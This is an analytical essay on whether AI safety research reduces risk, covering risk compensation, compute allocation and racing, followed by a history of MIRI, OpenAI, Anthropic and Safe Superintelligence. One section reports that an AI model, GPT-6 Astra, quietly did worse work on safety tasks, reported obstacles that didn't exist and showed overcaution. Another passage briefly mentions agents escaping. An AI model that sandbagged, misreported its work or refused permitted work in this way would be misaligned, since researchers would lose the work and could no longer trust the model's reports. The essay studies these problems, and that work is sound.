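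Wang and colleagues also thought at first that they had found a trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, scored best of the 18 at not completing harmful tasks. A model can score well on this measure by failing at harmful tasks as well as by refusing them, so the result may reflect incompetence as much as restraint.

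Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in September that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The studies support this. Larger models won't make safety research unnecessary, though they may solve some of the problems researchers now work on.

### When developers spend safety on speed

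Safety research that doesn't advance AI capabilities can still fail to reduce risk if developers respond by going faster. The research group Modeling Cooperation built a web application to explore a 2022 model of this effect by Robert Trager and four colleagues. The application begins with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align most AI systems cheaply and tell every company and government how, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

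The explanation is risk compensation. In the model, developers can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also makes higher levels more attractive. Drivers may similarly drive less carefully when they wear seatbelts, although this usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI developers have an additional reason to take risks because they are competing with one another.

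Suppose each unit of speed carries a 2% chance of disaster and a developer chooses 10 units, for a total risk of about 20%. A new safety measure halves the chance per unit to 1%, but the developer speeds up to 25 units, and the total risk rises to about 25%. (If the chances are independent, the totals are closer to 18% and 22%.) The measure would have reduced the total risk if the developer had stayed below about 20 units.

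A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why a developer might do this even without a rival. Suppose the developer earns 1 for each unit of speed if nothing goes wrong, loses 30 in a disaster, and can reach a speed of at most 25 units with existing technology. It then makes the following choices.

| Hazard per unit of speed | Speed the developer chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
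| 2% | 10 | 20% |
| 1.5% | 18.3 | 27.5% |
| 1.25% | 25 | 31% |
| 1% | 25 | 25% |
| 0.8% | 25 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 12.5% |

Halving the hazard benefits the developer, whose expected earnings rise from 2 to about 11. Everyone else faces a higher risk of disaster and gets none of those earnings. Total risk falls below its original level only when the hazard is under 0.8%.

The limit of 25 units represents what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be practical. Once a developer reaches the boundary, every further safety improvement reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can, while a fairly careful developer has more room to speed up. The boundary may move if better safety encourages people to invent faster technology, and some risk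 compensation would then return.

Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In Trager and colleagues' model, an improvement raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the competition has a particular mathematical form. The table also assumes a measure that works equally well at any speed. If the measure halved the hazard only for the first 10 units, the developer would choose 12.5 units and the risk would fall to 15%. If a regulator held the developer to 10 units, the full measure would cut the risk to 10%.

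Risk compensation is therefore a better argument for combining safety research with limits on speed than for doing less research. Without such limits, a safety result will probably do less good than it appears to in the laboratory.

### Making a dangerous system fit to release

The effect is larger if poor safety is the only reason a developer hasn't released its AI. In the same example, a more cautious developer that would lose 60 in a disaster wouldn't proceed if the hazard were 2%. At 1% it would choose 20 units, so the safety measure would raise the risk from zero to 20%.

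Making an ordinary product safer can lower or raise the total risk, depending on which faults are fixed. Nobody buys a factory robot that injures a worker every week, so its maker has to fix the fault before selling it. If the fix also removes the cause of rarer and more serious accidents, everybody benefits. If it prevents only the weekly injuries, factories may install thousands of robots that can still cause the more serious accidents.

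Whether such research does harm depends partly on what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and no careful company will release it until the chance is below 5%. Research lowers the chance to 4%, and a careful company releases the AI. If nobody would otherwise have released it, the research has added 4 percentage points of risk. But if there was more than a 10% chance that somebody reckless would have released the dangerous version, the research has lowered the total risk. If the AI only appears safe and its true risk is still 30%, the research lowers the total risk only if the chance of a reckless release was above 75%.

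Whether more safety research lowers the total risk also depends on how AI fails and how hard it is to make safe. If failures are gradual, partial progress reduces the harm. If AI is either safe or catastrophic and the problem is very hard, a little extra research may barely change the chance of solving it, yet still make weaker systems reliable enough to sell. People may then mistake the good record of those systems for evidence that the next one is safe. Extra research helps most when the problem is hard enough that existing efforts might fail but is still solvable.

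Companies already have reason to fix faults that annoy their customers, so an outside group that studies the same faults may only save them money. They have less reason to fund general theory about much more powerful systems, because competitors would share the benefit. Such theory is therefore a better choice for a charity, although somebody could use it to build a powerful but unsafe system. If nobody can tell whether the research is more likely to help or to be misused in this way, there is some reason to continue, since it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one in a hurry.

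### Could safety only postpone the disaster?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that AI safety measures may work like chalk given to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she fell from there, she would break a few bones. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, which would then kill her.

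Their argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a philosophical puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because these precautions don't make scalpels or burglars more powerful.

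An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. They add that near-perfect safety needs precise control, while almost any careless use of great power causes damage. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and would do more damage at those times as AI became more powerful.

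Another reply is that developers could limit what a failing AI can damage, so that failure is no worse when the AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think such measures have the same weaknesses. They also warn that a measure that makes some failures happen earlier and others later could increase the expected damage even if the average date stays the same, because the later failures are so much worse. But they accept that some measures make failure both less likely and less damaging.

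The most persuasive reply is that every failure matters, not only the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that an AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, may not be certain, and that a smaller disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one.

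A calculation shows what this dispute depends on. Suppose an early AI disaster would kill 10,000 people, a later one would kill a million, and a safety measure is sure to prevent the early one. Let *r* be the chance that the early disaster would frighten people into preventing the later one, and *q* the chance that the safety measure prevents the later one itself. Expected deaths are

- 10,000 + (1 − *r*) × 1,000,000 without the measure, and
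- (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 with it.

The measure saves lives on average if *r* is less than *q* plus 1 percentage point. The climbing argument works only if people would learn enough more from a disaster than from safety research to make up for the 10,000 deaths.

People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after its agents escaped in July 2026. Safety researchers can provide similar lessons by deliberately provoking failures in controlled tests and publishing the results. The argument is stronger against measures that hide small failures without fixing their cause, because those measures remove the warning and do nothing to prevent a later disaster.

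### Spending on safety early

The timing of a laboratory's safety research also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applied the earlier takeoff scenario, with its assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, to a single laboratory under a regulator. Capability research again gets half of the computing power and safety research gets 5%. The remaining 45% serves customers.

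The regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. Capability research keeps its half of the computing power, so AI advances as fast as before.

| Share of computing power for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
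| 25.8% for the first 30% of capability progress, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three plans. Early safety research does more good because what researchers learn reduces every later danger. Customers also lose less from early research because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models then.

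The 51% depends on how productive safety research is and how high the risk starts. Gan set the productivity so that a year's pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the pause would cut the risk only to 50%, the best early-spending plan lowers the risk to 58%. If the pause would cut it to 30%, the plan lowers the risk to 43%. If the risk starts at 25% instead of 75%, the plan lowers it to 14%.

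Some of Gan's harsher cases show how little safety research may achieve. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the risk at full speed is 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. If the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff, the same share lowers the risk from 99.98% to 99.25%.

Gan also tested a case in which safety work advances capability, with each unit of computing power spent on safety adding as much capability as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. With the 14.5% share, this raised the risk from 58.0% to 58.7%. The increase is small because the safety work still reduces danger far more than it speeds up AI.

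Spillover makes a larger difference to the best plan. Because safety work also helps to finish the takeoff, the regulator can move more computing power into safety work without greater loss to customers. A regulator who knew about the spillover in advance could lower the risk by another 5.4 percentage points, to about 53%. A laboratory without a regulator might use the spillover to go faster without doing more safety work, so this result doesn't show that spillover is harmless in a race.

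Gan also asked whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives researchers more time to learn before each new danger, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will eventually free up. In the main scenario, the computing power should come from customers if more than 63.5% of all computing power can serve them once the takeoff is over. But it should come from capability research if that research uses over 64% of the computing power to begin with. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, but it suggests that Anthropic should take the computing power for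 extra safety work from capability research. The company estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Slowing capability research would be less attractive if it also slowed safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two reasons to think it would. Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models can also do some of the research themselves, as OpenAI planned with its automated alignment researcher.

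Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time to use each model. If development goes twice as fast, each model is out of date in half the time, and researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one arrives.

A race reduces the amount of safety research completed before AI reaches a given level of capability, even if better AI greatly speeds up that research. Suppose AI spends 12 months at each level, and researchers complete one project a month at the first level, two at the second, four at the third and eight at the fourth. By the time AI reaches the fifth level, they have completed 180 projects. If a race cuts the time at each level to six months, they get better tools sooner but complete only 90 projects.

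Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when AI is about to pass that limit. These warnings help only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't.

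Extra time also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model, and that exposure accounts for half the danger at full speed in Gan's scenario. Extra time therefore helps only if companies let researchers learn from the models in the meantime.

The need for frontier models is therefore a good reason to give safety researchers early access to them, but a poor reason to build the next one sooner. If competitors won't share their models, a group may still have to keep up with them to have frontier models to study, but this could leave everyone else less time for safety research.

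### An AI that did worse work on safety

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a problem with GPT-6 Astra that weakened the hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Researchers had noticed in August that Astra was abandoning working solutions to safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news summary of the report.

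OpenAI tested whether its models perform differently on safety research than on capability research, using pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed almost no difference.

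Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 points when OpenAI left them out. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Some of the tasks, such as helping to train a model to evade monitoring, would have raised doubts in a person too. But Astra often did less work without telling anyone, so researchers could have wrongly concluded that an idea had failed.

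OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. According to IT之家, telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

The AI's reason for underperforming on safety research may matter less than the effect. If the hidden marking scheme were a fair measure of useful work, a laboratory would need 60% more AI labour to get the same results from safety research as from capability research. A laboratory that used the same AI for both could then unintentionally speed up capabilities more than safety. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi raises the worse possibility that an AI with bad goals could sabotage the research meant to correct its successors.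 thezvi also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who said the surprise was a sign that it was "time to back off" from letting AI improve itself.

The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about frontier models. Researchers couldn't have found this fault by studying the previous model, which didn't have it. But they needed time to notice it in the new one, and more than two months passed between the first complaints and the published report.

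### A checklist

Few projects will meet every condition below, and a donor will have to guess at several of them. More safety research is likely to lower the total risk when:

- the method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have, on measures that the researchers chose in advance;
- any extra capability it produces is proportionally smaller than the hazard it removes;
- developers can't turn the whole gain into speed, because they are already at their limit or because a rule holds them back;
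- the problem would persist in larger models, and companies wouldn't have paid to solve it anyway;
- the result fixes the cause of a failure and doesn't merely hide the early signs;
- people who decide whether to release an AI can see how much risk remains, and some of them would have released it without the research;
- the work starts early enough to protect against most of the danger, and its lessons still apply to stronger models;
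- researchers can study the newest models for long enough to learn from them, and somebody can stop development if the results are bad;
- researchers check whether any AI they use works as hard on safety as on other tasks.

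## What became of the groups founded to build AI safely?

People have been founding AI projects to make the technology safe for 25 years, so we can now compare their arguments with what happened. The founders of MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all thought that advanced AI might be catastrophic and that the existing developers were too careless, or too powerful, to handle it alone. MIRI never built an advanced AI and now campaigns to stop anyone else from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the industry. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars and works almost entirely in secret.

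### MIRI, from mathematics to a halt

At the start of 2013, MIRI moved from strategy to mathematics. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed that October, Muehlhauser said nobody else would do the technical work, while other groups had taken over much of the strategy. He said technical work also attracted cleverer people and made more headway with academics. He expected it to answer some strategic questions that armchair reasoning couldn't settle, such as how many of the possible AIs close to a Friendly one would be worse than one that only made paperclips.

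Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should plan to build an AI at all, or just publish results for other people. Yudkowsky said a Friendly AI didn't have to come out of "MIRI's basement", as long as it came from a project whose members had been worried enough from the beginning.

No such project turned up, and MIRI's own research stalled. In 2017 it began a new line of research that involved more programming. It later kept much of this work secret, and in December 2020 it announced that the work had largely failed. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that humanity was almost certain not to solve alignment in time. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI reorganised around that goal in January 2024, putting policy and public communication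 ahead of research. It thought alignment research had very little chance of succeeding before somebody built a superintelligence, unless governments intervened. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's position in 2001, when he argued that there was no "we" who could give up a technology. That objection is still a good one, but his opinion of the alternative, having careful people build AI, changed. In his old example, the long-shot plan to avoid the danger had a total risk of 85.5%, against 20% for careful people building AI. If careful people would fail 95% of the time, the long shot is the better plan.

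MIRI may have had its largest effect on the people it was trying to warn. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is not a neutral judge of who is to blame for the race, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that MIRI ran.

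### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit and whose staff would be paid like a start-up's.

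The founders feared AI falling under the wrong person's control at least as much as they feared the AI itself. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two of them, Greg Brockman and the neural-network researcher Ilya Sutskever, recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". Altman also heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the project. Bidding for researchers is a milder response than cutting safety, but if Altman heard correctly, a rival reacted to the newcomer very quickly.

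Altman also proposed a safeguard, a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He described it in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published. The first directors would be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders, so the people who wanted to build the technology would have had three of the five votes on whether it was too dangerous.

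OpenAI launched that December, promising to benefit humanity as a whole without needing to make a profit. Within a week the blogger Scott Alexander warned in an essay that if AI could improve very suddenly, sharing designs with everyone would favour whoever took the fewest precautions. Sutskever discussed the essay with his co-founders and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He thought openness would help with recruitment in the meantime.

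The need for money changed OpenAI's plans more than any argument about safety did. Musk wrote, in an email that Fortune (2024) quoted from OpenAI, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk had already left, after the others refused to let him take control or merge OpenAI into Tesla. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that he founded xAI in 2023. Other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, so OpenAI, which was created to compete with Google, gave rise to three more competitors.

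Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026), and asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit business. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland decided after about two hours that he had sued too late. The judge accepted this advisory verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

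The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before the jurors could consider whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises to him. The documents the trial made public are more useful than its result. OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and the two sides do compete. Musk said he would appeal.

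### Anthropic's calculated bet

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They had done much to make OpenAI formidable. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, which described the language model that made OpenAI's approach famous. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work showing how predictably language models improve with size, and Dario Amodei had been in charge of research.

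Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. Altman made the same argument in 2015, but in Anthropic's version OpenAI is one of the companies that someone else should beat.

Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute's plan in 2012, joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the company in an interview with Wiblin that July. He described several ways a company can reduce risk, all of which require its models to be among the best. It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can earn a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that rivals also have to compete on responsibility and may come up with measures of their own. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave in tests and in use, whatever its rivals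 do.

Karnofsky modeled the first of these on a campaign for farm animals that he had helped to fund. Persuading legislators to ban factory farming was very hard, but a handful of protesters could often get a company to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies kept perhaps half of those promises, or somewhat more. He thought the campaign had done more good than anything else his foundation had paid for. The approach works only where a measure is cheap and still helps a fair amount, and he accepted that it improves a situation without making it good.

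Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky said most of its competitors didn't want to slow down and would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people. He thought that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off on balance.

On this view, people like him do speed AI up. Suppose they do 10% of the industry's capability research, and the rate of progress rises with the square root of the amount of research. If they all left, progress would slow by about 5%, and an AI that would have taken five years would take about three months longer. If that delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, they have to lower it by more than that to justify staying. These numbers are invented, but a safety-minded employee of a frontier company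 has to believe that staying lowers the risk by more than the delay from leaving would.

Karnofsky was open about his large financial stake in Anthropic, which comes from his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. He said people would be right not to see him as neutral wherever he worked. His description of Anthropic's competitors is now partly out of date. Since the interview, Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone paused, and Altman has backed parts of Dario Amodei's pacing plan. But no competitor has yet given up much by taking these positions.

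Some critics think Anthropic does harm by making the race to build advanced AI respectable. Researchers who fear AI can help build it without feeling reckless if they join a company that shares their fear. Politicians and investors may conclude that the danger can't be very serious if the people who talk about it most are selling the product. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, noted that Anthropic, which has warned that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people, expected to be worth $1.5 trillion on the stock market. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, after a close reading, found that the company's filing for the share sale mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

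Anthropic could also make people more worried about AI, because a warning from a company with some of the world's best models is harder to dismiss than one from a small charity. Nobody has measured how many people Anthropic has alarmed and how many it has reassured.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. They wanted to develop a safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial launches. SSI therefore avoids one objection to OpenAI and Anthropic, since a company with no products can't start a price war or rush a chatbot to market.

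Two years later, SSI had released no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By then it had raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross, its first chief executive, left in 2025 to join Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up.

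SSI may not keep to its original plan of releasing nothing before superintelligence. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier, because development could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close.

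A secret laboratory reveals little that careless rivals could use to advance their own AI, but it also shares no safety methods with them. In the earlier break-even formula, nearly all of SSI's possible benefit therefore depends on its chance of winning and on whether its AI would be safer, neither of which outsiders can judge. Nvidia saw some of the research before investing, but a chip company looking for a good customer has no particular reason to care how safe the research is.

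### Did they make AI arrive sooner?

OpenAI almost certainly sped up the race to develop AI. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. It announced a competitor to ChatGPT in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories that April. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

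This is about the most direct evidence there could be of a rival's reaction. OpenAI was founded out of concern that Google might be careless with AI, and it led Google to release its own AI in a hurry. It's much harder to estimate how many months or years the world lost, because Google researchers had already invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, and somebody would eventually have released a good chatbot.

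Anthropic began with more restraint. It had trained a first version of its model, Claude, by the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later it released Claude 3, and said the largest version did better than GPT-4 on standard tests. In 2025 its coding agent, Claude Code, became one of the products that competitors had to match. As Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

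That is a large change in three and a half years, and it is the critics' best evidence. Defenders can point out that Anthropic's restraint in 2022 achieved very little, because ChatGPT appeared a few months later anyway. Both may be right, since Anthropic's restraint did not stop the race and the company has since sped it up.

Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If Anthropic hadn't existed, investors might have put some of that money into other AI developers, but probably not all of it. Computing orders that large also encourage suppliers to build more chip factories and data centres, which any later competitor can use.

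SSI has probably had a much smaller effect so far, though it competes for the same researchers and chips. MIRI's effect came through the people it interested in AGI, and would be the hardest to measure.

### Which safety methods did rivals copy?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the power of its models to the safeguards it had in place. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. This is what one would expect if Karnofsky's account is right.

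But outside pressure could also explain why both rivals followed Anthropic. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for a summit in November 2023. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was promoting the same idea and helped Anthropic with its policy. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's example mattered. If it did, there was perhaps a 90% chance that both rivals would follow within a year. If it didn't, government pressure might still have made the chance 60%. Seeing both follow should then raise the person's estimate only to 60%, so it is weak evidence that the example mattered.

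OpenAI has a good record on this point too. It helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which nearly every AI company has used, and it set an early example of caution in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 in stages while it looked for misuse. In 2022, Anthropic showed how to train a model on another model's judgements, with a written list of principles guiding those judgements. Training with written principles has since become common, and OpenAI uses its own document.

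The most recent case is the outside evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan. Altman promised to follow Anthropic's example, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since agreed to "at least some form" of the arrangement. The order of events is clearer here than in 2023.

Rivals have so far copied measures that required little sacrifice or that improved their products. This fits the comparison with cage-free eggs, and together these measures may add a lot of safety. There is no good example of a rival copying a measure that slowed it down substantially. Such an example would be much better evidence that one developer can change what the others are willing to give up.

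### Influence on the law

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful AI. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for failing to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law that September and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had argued for federal rules instead of separate state ones, and Brockman, its president, helped pay for a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws. Anthropic has given money to the other side. On this record Anthropic has pushed harder for regulation than OpenAI, though it has rarely asked for anything that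 would have stopped its own work.

SB 53 may be the best example of a safety-focused company's influence. Unlike a voluntary policy, a law also covers developers that don't care about safety. Legislators could see that the rule was practical because several companies were already publishing frameworks. However, the law mostly requires companies to describe what they do, and it doesn't limit the risk they may take.

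Amodei went further in late 2026 with a second essay on pacing. According to Mowshowitz, it sets out five things that AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. MIRI wants an international halt, which is much more than any company wants. No government has imposed a halt, but MIRI's call for one may have made smaller demands look moderate. SSI has said very little in public about regulation or anything else.

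### Promises under commercial pressure

OpenAI's founders expected a nonprofit board to put humanity ahead of investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days of being dismissed, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

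The board had the legal right to do what it did. It lost because employees and investors could take the company's value elsewhere, and many of them were about to become rich. The directors also explained themselves badly, so a better-prepared board might have won.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI had promised the team they led a fifth of its existing computing power for work on controlling superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. In October 2025 the company finished converting into an ordinary share-issuing business with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, and a safety committee can stop a release. Investors valued the business at $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's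 *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI can still give up a product over safety problems. In the autumn of 2026, it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures and offered a cheaper model instead, Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #188*. The next issue, *AI #189*, mentions that the company had dismissed three safety employees. The withdrawal is better evidence because OpenAI had to give something up, while it is hard to draw much from the dismissals without knowing the reasons for them.

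Both companies have also loosened their written promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first disclose the change publicly and check that it didn't add much to the overall risk. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on risk.

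So the two companies ended up with rather similar rules, in which their caution depends on what their competitors do. In the pacing models, a conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one, because a rival can't take advantage of it. But a promise to be careful if others are careful restrains nobody when everyone is already racing. Anthropic's critics also fairly object to the timing, since the company had won the trust of employees and donors partly because of its original commitment.

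In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It created five classes of stock, and only one of them is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. The following summary draws on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
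|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace most of the directors, who have that power. Investors alone can't force the company to put profit first, and Anthropic warns them that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. This is better protection against shareholders than OpenAI has, at least on paper.

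The trust offers less protection against the founders, who, Mowshowitz points out, can overrule it together with employees. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal way to get the same result. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

The founders lose control after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining, according to Lichtenberg. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. For now, Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic can allow this because stock-exchange rules don't require companies controlled by a single holder to have an independent nominating committee. A separate board committee handles safety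 and risk.

No serious dispute has yet tested this arrangement. If the trustees ever want to stop a valuable model that the founders want to release, the result will depend largely on the employees, many of whom will own a lot of stock. SSI is even further from such a test. It has had no sales to lose, although investors who have put in $7 billion will presumably want a return eventually.

### The world without them

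To know whether these groups reduced the risk, someone would have to compare this history with what would have happened if they had never existed. Given the same facts about Anthropic, its defenders tend to imagine the same race with a less careful company in its place, while its critics tend to imagine a slower race.

It is unclear what would have happened if Anthropic's seven founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have made the company more cautious, and the 2023 board might have had stronger allies. They might also have given OpenAI a larger lead, or lost the internal arguments and left one at a time. A larger lead could have been good or bad, depending on whether OpenAI used the time for safety.

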